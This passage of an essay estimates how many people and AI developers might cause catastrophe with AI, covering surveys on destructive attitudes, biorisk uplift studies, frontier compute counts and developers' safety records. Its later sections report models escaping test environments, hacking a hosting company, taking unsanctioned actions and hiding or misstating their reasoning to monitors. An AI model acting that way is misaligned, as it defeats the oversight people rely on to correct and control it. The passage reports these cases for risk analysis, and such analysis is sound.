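RISE wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small group of environmentally conscious revolutionaries, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*, Kallenborn and Ackerman's short version of their paper. They point out that a group with this plan would avoid any method that left the planet uninhabitable. By the same logic, a misaligned AI would have been of little use to RISE or Aum, because it could not be relied on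 to spare the people they wanted to survive.

A more recent attacker had no such plans for the future. In May 2025 a 25-year-old man set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. The FBI called the attack terrorism and described his views as nihilistic. In material he left behind, he objected that nobody consents to being born. His attack was closer in intent to true omnicide than anything Aum did, because he was apparently willing to die and was hostile to human life as such. It also resembles the negative utilitarian violence that Kallenborn and Ackerman had not yet seen in 2023. But he attacked one building, and nobody can know whether he would have used a weapon that killed everyone.

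Counting plots like these gives only a lower bound on the residual, since most people who would press a doomsday button will never try to build one. Rates of mass murder followed by suicide are also an imperfect guide. These killers meet both of Torres's conditions on a small scale, but many choose relatives, or people they blame for something, and have no wish to harm strangers. The rates also miss anyone who would act only if the method were easy. No one seems to have turned them into an estimate of the residual.

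### What surveys can measure

Political scientists have at least asked ordinary people about destruction. Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023), in *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, report eight surveys of 10,921 people in total, conducted in the United States between February 2018 and February 2022. They measured what they call the need for chaos, a wish to tear down the existing order and start afresh, by asking people how far they agreed with seven statements. One says of political and social institutions, "just let them all burn". Another is "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things."

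In the first survey, of 1,004 American adults, the average score was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most people scored near 0, but a minority agreed with many of the statements. Some people agree with almost any statement in a survey, so Petersen and colleagues later added two statements with the opposite meaning, and the spread of scores hardly changed.

In a related study, *Some people just want to watch the world burn* (2021), Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues looked at Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. They found that roughly 20 per cent of people have a high need for chaos, more than this average might suggest. PsyPost (2022) quotes them as saying that a considerable fraction of this group does not want destruction for its own sake, and imagines rebuilding society's institutions without violence. Arceneaux calls these people "rebuilders" in an interview for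 Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn*. A smaller group has the highest scores and wants both to burn society down and to destroy beautiful things.

Even this smaller group is a poor proxy for the apocalyptic residual. The statement about burning concerns institutions, and a person can want to see Congress burn without wanting to kill anyone. Petersen and colleagues also explain the need for chaos as a strategy for gaining status. It is strongest in people who crave dominance and feel that society has pushed them aside, and who may do better once the existing order is gone. Destroying the world would defeat that strategy, because gaining status requires being alive and having other people to outrank.

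Respondents also risk nothing by agreeing with a statement. The researchers, quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, say the answers reflect what people entertain "when they sit alone (and, perhaps, lonely) in front of the computer". Fitz, Stecula and colleagues (2025) note in *Mindset to gain?* that nobody knows whether people who say in these surveys that they are willing to do risky or violent things would actually do them. They also cite evidence that surveys overstate support for political violence when they ask about it in the abstract. A respondent who approves of "violence" may be thinking of something as minor as a broken window.

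Fitz and colleagues tested how high scorers make decisions in two experiments with 2,704 and 3,002 American adults. They asked participants to imagine that a deal in Congress would affect six million jobs. One option would save two million jobs for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all six million and a two-in-three chance of saving none. Half the participants saw the same options described as jobs lost. Most people chose the certain option when the descriptions were of jobs saved and gambled when they were of jobs lost. People with a high need for chaos did the reverse. If they only wanted destruction, they might have gambled both times, but they became cautious when the options were described as losses. This is only a hint that their destructiveness has limits, because answering a hypothetical question about jobs is very different from deciding whether to use a doomsday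 weapon.

The same person may also answer differently in another year. *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* follows Petersen and colleagues in treating the need for chaos as a mindset that arises when people with certain personalities face certain circumstances, rather than as a stable trait.

Even with a better questionnaire, we would learn little from a survey about a group this rare. If one person in a million belongs to the residual, a sample of 10,921 people will contain 0.01 of them on average. If all 10,921 honestly answered that they would not end humanity, we could conclude only that the true fraction is probably below about one in 3,600, which could still mean more than two million people worldwide. In practice, some people would answer yes carelessly or as a joke. If 1 per cent did so, the false answers would outnumber the true ones by 10,000 to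 one. No pollster seems to have put this question to a representative sample.

### Whether AI is widening the means

Anthropic's Dario Amodei worries that there may be many malicious but otherwise average people, and that if they get an easy way to kill millions, one of them will eventually use it. His warning, quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, is Bostrom's argument with AI as the technology that makes mass killing easy.

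At present, few people have both the skill and the desire to make a biological weapon. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedical science every year, but the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, infers that having the skills doesn't necessarily make someone want to use them this way.

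The inference is sound, but it doesn't count against Bostrom's guess. Ten thousand doctorates a year for 25 years makes 250,000 people. At one in a million, the chance that any of them belongs to the residual is only about 22 per cent, so we should expect a quiet record. The record does count against a much higher figure, such as one in a thousand, which would mean about 250 such people. Even this is uncertain, because most biologists could not make a weapon of mass destruction if they tried.

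AI could break this pattern by giving skill to people who have only the motive. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) tested part of this idea in a randomized trial. In the trial, 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and the others with the internet but no AI. Transformer reports that only 5 to 7 per cent of each group completed the three core tasks, and that AI made no significant difference. Participants often named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

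If the groups were about equal in size, four or five people in each completed the core tasks. With so few completions, the trial could have missed anything but a large effect on completing all of them. It is fairly strong evidence that the AI of mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. It doesn't show whether AI helped them a little, or how much it would help someone with training.

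Written tests had been more alarming. In spring 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems from the nonprofit SecureBio. So models of about the same generation could beat experts at answering questions without clearly helping novices in the lab. Lab work also requires a beginner to know what to ask, notice what has gone wrong, and have steady hands.

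AI has improved a lot since then. In December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the company's threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The companies made these judgements about their own models, and Anthropic said of an earlier model that it was unsure how its test results translate into real-world help.

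Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were still more worried about skilled people than about novices. A disgruntled virologist with AI is more likely to succeed than an untrained person with AI. AI may also help with logistics, which could matter more to a group that already has scientists. Aum's attack could have killed hundreds or even thousands of people if the cult had carried out its original plan, and Transformer suggests that today's AI might have helped the cult avoid its mistakes.

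If the experts are right, AI has so far made a small pool of capable actors more dangerous, but has not put billions of people in the position of Bostrom's bomb-makers. If one person in a million belongs to the residual, a pool of 100,000 trained people would probably contain none of them, while a pool of 100 million novices would contain about 100.

Members of the residual might also use AI as the weapon. Kallenborn and Ackerman imagine a terrorist who builds a superintelligence and ignores all advice about making it safe. Many people could try this if it takes only a laptop and an internet connection, but if it takes an enormous data centre, the main danger is a radicalised insider. If one person in a million belongs to the residual, a company with 5,000 employees would have a 0.5 per cent chance of employing a member, assuming apocalyptic views are no more common in the AI industry than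 elsewhere.

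## How many organisations can build and deploy a dangerous AI

Recklessness may be far more common than a willingness to destroy civilisation, so even if only a few developers can build a dangerous AI, one of them could be reckless. The number who can depends on how capable an AI must be to do damage on Bostrom's scale, which nobody knows. This section assumes it must be about as capable as the best models of late 2026. If the real threshold is higher, nobody can build such a system yet, and the count stays at zero until the first developer reaches it.

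### The leading developers

Training a model at this level takes a very large number of specialised chips. The research group Epoch AI measures developers' computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the five developers, all American, that probably had the most computing power at the end of 2025.

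| Developer | H100-equivalents (median estimate) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

A list based on chips alone would leave out Chinese companies. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But Chinese models are not that far behind. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the best models that Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai released in April 2026 scored between 149 and 152, while OpenAI's best model that month scored 159. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading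 Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well on short hacking tasks as an Anthropic model released five months earlier. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is harder to place, but Epoch AI includes it among the companies known to have enough hardware for large-scale training.

That makes ten developers, five in the United States and five in China. Another eight are doubtful cases. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it knows little about the scale of Microsoft's and Amazon's own efforts. Nvidia, Huawei and the French company Mistral have all trained large models, though not recently at the frontier. Tencent, Xiaomi and MiniMax made three of the five most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in July 2026 (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*,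 2026), but customers there care about price as well as capability.

A looser test gives a similar number. The European Union's AI Act treats models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) as posing "systemic risks". By about mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 such models from 12 developers: seven American, three Chinese, one French and one Saudi. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed this threshold in 2023, and the most advanced models are now trained with far more computation.

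A stricter test leaves two. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of Epoch's index in November 2026.

### What it costs

Epoch AI estimates that Elon Musk's xAI spent about $490 million to train Grok 4, its leading model of July 2025. The training took 246 million H100-hours, which would take a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips more than three months, and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

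The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing an AI model. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development, and about a tenth of that went on the runs that produced its released models, according to Epoch AI. Most of the rest went on experiments and other research. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, including what it needs to serve its users. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

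The rising cost of staying at the frontier keeps the leading group small. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year.

Reaching any fixed level of capability, however, takes less and less computing power, because developers find better algorithms and better data. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the requirement falls by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. Epoch AI's best guess, published in its newsletter, is 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The highest serious estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development.

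Chips also deliver about 49 per cent more performance per dollar each year. If both trends continued for three years, matching Grok 4 would cost about $18 million at the slow end of Epoch's range and about $150,000 at its best guess. After five years the best guess implies less than $700, which is hard to believe, so either the rate can't last that long or it doesn't measure what a newcomer would experience.

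Some evidence supports the second explanation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose efficiency gains grow with the amount of computing used. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to Epoch AI's description of the paper's experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one small scale, and 26 times as efficient at thirty times that scale. A small developer would therefore gain less from these innovations than the average rate suggests. However, the experiments were tiny by industry standards, and the paper extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude.

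Followers have caught up with leading developers using far less computing. In January 2026, half a year after Grok 4 came out, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, against 147 for Grok 4. Epoch AI's estimates imply that training Kimi K2.5 took little more than 1 per cent of the computing used to train Grok 4. The comparison overstates Moonshot's advantage, because Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size and the estimate of Grok 4's computing is speculative.

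### How the number could grow

Cheaper training lets more organisations create a dangerous system. A developer that trains its own model can give it misaligned aims that no earlier model had, and may have less money to spend looking for them. Followers can also save on research by copying what works, or train their models on a better model's outputs, which the industry loosely calls distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) offers a low-confidence guess that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in computing power severalfold without closing it.

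Open-weight models mainly spread the ability to use a system, because anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can run it. Since January 2026, the best models with public weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The lag varies with what is tested. For hacking, AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the hacking lag at 6 to 7 months as of October 2026.

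The lag varies a good deal around these averages. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, describes open models nearly catching up with one leading model, then falling behind when the next comes out. DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release. The lag also depends on whether a few companies choose to publish their models' weights. Meta used to champion open weights but has backed away from them, and Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same. The figures compare open models only with models that customers can use, so a company that keeps its best model to itself is further ahead than they show.

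A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, according to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026). He therefore thinks governments should stop people from training catastrophically dangerous models. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. If the model were misaligned, any user could deploy it without having made a mistake in training.

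Open weights also give more people some ability to create dangerous AI. A user can retrain a harmless model into a harmful one, either deliberately or by accidentally rewarding it for the wrong thing. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if people could modify it into one that does direct harm, or if it could substantially help to develop one. An open model that automates AI research would meet that definition, because it would give its users the means to create more dangerous systems without a huge training cluster of their own.

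A thief who steals a model's weights has the model immediately. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and a developer makes many copies of a model while training it. An employee could take a copy more easily than an outsider. Like an open release, theft spreads the ability to use and modify a model, though at first to only one new actor. Theft is particularly worrying if the developer withheld the model because of bad test results, since the thief might never see them. Stealing the research behind a model would spread the ability to create one, because the thief could skip most of the expensive experiments.

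Customers who build agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks) on someone else's model are the largest group by far. They decide what an agent is told to do, which tools it has and how closely anyone watches it, but the model's aims come mostly from its developer. If the model is sound, a careless customer is more likely to cause limited damage, such as losing a database, than a global catastrophe. If the model is misaligned, the developer has already deployed a dangerous system. Customers of a hosted service therefore rarely create such a system, but they do give it more opportunities to act. The developer can also monitor them, block their requests or cut them off, which it can't do to someone who has downloaded the weights.

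### Several teams, or a single leader

The number of companies may understate how many groups can independently decide to build and deploy a dangerous AI. According to Epoch AI, a developer with a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. If ten companies each have three teams that can start using a new model internally without approval, thirty groups could make a reckless decision, compared with ten if a single committee at each company must approve every use. An organisation chart would not be enough to establish the number, because internal use can begin with a researcher letting an experimental model edit some code.

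Owning chips is also different from building models. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre. The owners of rented chips could perhaps stop a dangerous training run, but that doesn't make them additional developers.

There may also be only one capable actor. If the leader is six months ahead when it first builds a dangerous system, nobody else can build one for six months. AI could lengthen that lead, since the company with the best models can use them to speed up its own research. Epoch AI called this effect "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" in April 2026 but expected that to change within a few years. Computing power may also become more concentrated. Anthropic and OpenAI together used perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. If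 they keep growing a third faster than everyone else, their share reaches about 80 per cent within five years, in what Epoch AI calls a naive illustration.

If one company leads, the risk depends on its threshold and on how well it checks, and the number of careful developers trailing it no longer matters.

### Whether the careless are also incompetent

The most reckless developers may never manage to build a dangerous AI, because a frontier model requires thousands of things to go right and a company that is careless about safety may be careless about everything else.

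Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that building superintelligence with current methods would cause a catastrophe, reply that cutting corners is often a competitive strategy. They make this argument in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's managers knew about and downplayed flaws in the flight control system of the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies were giants in highly competitive industries, and still are. Yudkowsky and Soares also quote a headline from July 2025, when xAI won a US Defense Department contract while a version of its chatbot was still identifying itself as Adolf Hitler.

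These cases were chosen because the companies survived. One could also list firms that cut corners and went bankrupt, and neither list would show whether carelessness helps on average. Volkswagen and Boeing were also very large long before these scandals, so their size is not evidence that cheating made them competitive. But the objection is that reckless firms can't reach the frontier, and a few counterexamples are enough to refute that.

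xAI is the most relevant example and the most mixed. Epoch AI's rough estimates imply that Grok 4 took more than seven times as much computing as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored three points higher. Money and chips brought xAI close to the frontier despite this inefficiency. There is no sign that carelessness helped, and xAI's decision to rent out a data centre to a competitor does not suggest that it was winning.

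Some safety work also makes products better. Customers don't want an agent that ignores instructions or lies about having finished a job, so a developer that can't prevent this will lose business. But developers lose business mainly for carelessness that customers can see, and the systems that worry Carlsmith seem well behaved. A developer that underrates or accepts a small chance of catastrophe is therefore more likely to stay in business than one that overlooks ordinary faults.

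Barnett argues that the leaders of AI companies are selected for believing in the benefits of advanced AI, since people who think it too dangerous are less likely to start such a company. A firm that is bad at training models can still deploy one that it downloads.

### Estimates for 2026 and 2031

The estimates below count organisations that could build a system as capable as the frontier models of late 2026. The low and middle estimates for 2031 instead count organisations that could build a system at whatever level of capability is dangerous at that time.

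| Estimate | Late 2026 | Late 2031 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 1 | Only developers at the very top count, and one later pulls far ahead |
| Middle | 10 | 10 to 17 | Developers within several months of the leader count |
| High | About 100 | About 3,000 | Anyone with enough chips can copy today's frontier |

The low estimate starts with Anthropic and OpenAI and rests on the assumption that automated research eventually leaves one of them, or another company, as the sole leader.

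The middle estimate starts with the five American and five Chinese developers. Forecasts of how many will be near the frontier mostly count models, and one company can release several. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that the number of models trained with at least a tenth as much computing as the largest will stay at roughly 15 a year. In the median scenario of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the number grows by 11 per cent a year. If the number of developers likewise stays constant or grows by 11 per cent a year, there will be between 10 and 17 in five years. Epoch's other scenarios for 2030 range from 3 models near the frontier to 56, so the middle estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

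The high estimate is a limit set by hardware. The world had about 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025, and the five largest American developers used about 6 million of them. The other 10 million could make up 100 clusters of 100,000 chips, each large enough to train a model like Grok 4 in a few months. If the computing required halves every year, which is the slow end of Epoch's range, the same chips could support about 3,000 such training runs at once by 2031. This ignores new chips, which would raise the figure. It also assumes that 3,000 organisations would have the money, staff and know-how to use the chips, which is much more doubtful.

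These figures exclude organisations that could run a dangerous model but not build one. If a developer openly released a dangerous model that needed eight chips to run, the same 10 million chips could run more than a million copies. According to Epoch AI, models that fit on a home computer have matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less, so even more people could eventually be able to deploy a dangerous model.

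The middle estimate seems the most useful for the first year after somebody builds a dangerous system. The first developer will be alone for at least a short time, and its closest rivals will probably follow within months. The much larger estimates require either an open release or several years of falling training costs.

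## How leading AI developers have treated serious risk

As far as outsiders know, no developer has yet had to decide what to do with an AI that could cause a catastrophe on Bostrom's scale. We therefore have to estimate how many of the ten leading developers would deploy such an AI if it were misaligned. Deploying it includes using it only inside the company, to write code and run experiments. We base the estimate on what the developers' leaders and researchers believe about the danger, and on how the companies have treated smaller risks.

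### Stated probabilities

Few company leaders have put a number on the danger. The best-known estimate is Dario Amodei's, at 10 to 25 per cent. Elon Musk, whose SpaceXAI is also among the ten, told the podcaster Joe Rogan in February 2025 that he saw a 20 per cent chance of annihilation. In 2023 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that "the risks are clearly here", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*.

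AI researchers disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI covered 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent in autumn 2023 gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent. They answered before most of the advances that worry people now, so their views may have changed.

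People who work on existential risk give higher figures, as expected, since people who think the risk is negligible rarely choose to work on it. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting on the subject gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 per cent.

The widest spread comes from a 2022 tournament in which experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37 per cent, after leaving out a few answers of exactly zero and then the top and bottom 5 per cent.

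The highest of these estimates is about 390,000 times the lowest. Differences in definition can't explain this gap, because everyone answered the same question. If both estimates were within a factor of 600 of the figure the evidence supports, they could differ by a factor of at most 360,000, so at least one of them was off by a factor of more than 600.

We can't tell from the arithmetic whether the optimists or the pessimists are wrong. Pessimists can be as badly wrong as optimists, and if they are, the world loses cures and wealth by waiting. But the reckless share is about what developers would do with an AI that really is dangerous, and in that situation the optimists are wrong. They would also be hard to persuade, because a developer that first put the chance of danger at one in a million would need evidence a thousand times more likely to come from a dangerous system than from a safe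 one to raise its estimate to even 0.1 per cent.

### The promise to stop

Anthropic used to promise that it would slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. In February 2026 it dropped that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards it intends to have as its models improve. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin included this change in a list of complaints about the company. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the list and Amodei's reply. Calvin also objected that Anthropic had written a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on internal use.

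Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He wrote that Anthropic's strategy is a "race to the top", in which it raises standards for everyone by showing that careful development is possible. He thinks this works much better when the company is at the frontier. He also listed things Anthropic had done at a commercial cost, including delaying its Mythos model, adding strict safeguards against biological weapons, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and supporting a California safety law when regulation was unpopular.

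Those drawbacks were real, but most of Amodei's examples concern misuse, legislation or foreign rivals, while the abandoned promise was about what Anthropic would do if it could not vouch for its own model. A promise to stop unilaterally applies whatever rivals do. Without it, Anthropic can argue that a worse company would otherwise go first, and that argument raises the level of risk it will accept.

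This doesn't mean Anthropic would deploy a model it believed to be dangerous. The old promise may not have constrained the company much anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares complain on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Anthropic had already altered its commitments at the last minute when it could not meet them. If they are right, the new policy more accurately describes how the company was always going to decide.

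### Right answers from weak evidence

Anthropic publishes long assessments of the danger from its own models. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, it argues that its models probably lack strong hidden capabilities and are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. If they did have such misalignment, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent a catastrophe. Its case therefore depends more on the models being harmless than on its ability to stop them.

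METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed these assessments several times. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), three of its staff, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

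The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic has since announced terms that give outside evaluators more access.

METR had made a similar complaint in the spring. In February, Anthropic had concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed, but added that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. That evidence included a small staff survey about how people used the model, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement mostly on information from after the release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had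 automated a key field of research.

Waiting to see what happens is a reasonable way to check a weak model, but it is useless for an AI whose first serious failure is a catastrophe.

A third review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the same topic in the August report. METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had much better access this time. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's word.

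Anthropic has disclosed some plain oversights. It failed for eleven months to notice a gap in the classifiers that screen for help with chemical and biological weapons, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes lapses including a production run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour and a case in which unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources.

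None of this caused any known catastrophic harm, and we know about it because Anthropic reported it. A company that published nothing would look better, even if its practices were worse. Still, if Anthropic's methods would also rate a dangerous model as low-risk, the company could deploy one in good faith, though after METR's reviews it would be hard to call that mistake blameless.

### Escapes and delays

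In the summer of 2026, models from several developers broke out of their test environments. OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and later turned out to have built their own message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes. The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in its own tests, most by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

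Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails. Anthropic first told Congress that its incidents were best understood as a misconfiguration rather than evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from that explanation, and Amodei has conceded that the company could have handled it better. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic still blames poor operational security but also names two alignment problems: the models reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

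Anthropic had described both tendencies in documents about earlier models. Developers use imperfectly aligned models when they judge that the likely harm from known faults is small enough. This is an ordinary engineering decision for a model that can't do much damage. But a developer may keep making the same decision after models become capable enough for the same faults to be catastrophic.

The companies have also held models back:

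| Model | What the company did | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Restricted access | The US government asked it to, because of the models' hacking abilities |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | Offered only a preview to trusted partners before the July release | The US government wanted time to assess it |
| Astra (OpenAI) | Slowed the release, then limited the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers | It could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities |
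| Model 2 (Anthropic) | Had no plans to release it, but used it heavily inside the company | It was one of many exploratory versions |

The government had asked for the restrictions in the first two cases (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #77*, 2026), so those cases tell us little about the companies' own caution. The Astra case is better evidence. Altman said OpenAI had always intended to act if capabilities outstripped safety and alignment. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took this remark as a signal that the model was showing signs of misalignment. The delay was awkward because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, but it was short. By the start of September, less than a month after the news of the slowdown, OpenAI was saying that it would soon release the model broadly (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*,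 2026).

Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains models it doesn't intend to release, and that it used one of them, Model 2, for coding, for agents and for generating data (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The decision not to release Model 2 is therefore not an example of restraint. A misaligned model doing that work could tamper with its successors or with the company's security even if no customer ever used it.

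### Doubts among the staff

Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, attributes this to more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, who said the models had proved difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think these problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

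Two dozen anonymous sources can show that there is a serious argument inside the companies, but not how many people are on each side, especially since people who are alarmed have more reason to call a reporter. Fortune (2026) also reported concern among employees, however, quoting a warning in its coverage of an Anthropic researcher's resignation in September that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." The same person said that the companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

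OpenAI replied to Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. It also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." That is correct, and it makes the fact that neither company has released these models less reassuring. Some staff favour keeping future frontier models for internal use only, which would protect the public from misuse but would still give a misaligned model access to the company that made it.

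Employees who object may stop an AI company's bad decision, or at least make it public. But if the company goes ahead after its own researchers have warned that a model is unsafe, and they turn out to be right, it will have been reckless rather than merely negligent, unless it can justify the risk.

### The developers who publish less

Most of this evidence concerns two companies, and some of the other eight have much thinner records. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks outside experts to grade companies' safety practices twice a year. For its summer 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies. According to Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026), Anthropic came first, leading in five of the six areas, but the industry failed on existential safety. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety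 commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that a third-party review published the same week found leading companies backing away from some of their safety protocols.

In an earlier round of grading, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were far ahead of the rest. Axios reports that xAI and Meta had frameworks for managing risk but no commitments to monitor safety, and had not shown more than minimal spending on safety research. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had published no safety framework and failed that category.

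A grade like this mainly measures what a company says in public. DeepSeek could have careful internal rules that it has never published, and another company could publish an excellent framework and ignore it. DeepSeek also releases the weights of its models, so outsiders such as the UK's AI Security Institute can examine them far more freely than closed models. Since the Chinese developers are some months behind, they have had less reason so far to prepare for the most extreme risks.

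The failing grades carry less weight given those points, but they still matter. Staff who think their company is breaking its framework have less to appeal to if nobody outside has seen it. Developers that release weights also need to be more careful beforehand, because they can't take a model back. The early signs are discouraging. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that a tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents found large differences between them, with open-weight models doing worst. The tracker doesn't measure developers' intentions, but a developer that releases a badly behaved agent either didn't test it properly or was willing to accept the result.

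### The charge of recklessness

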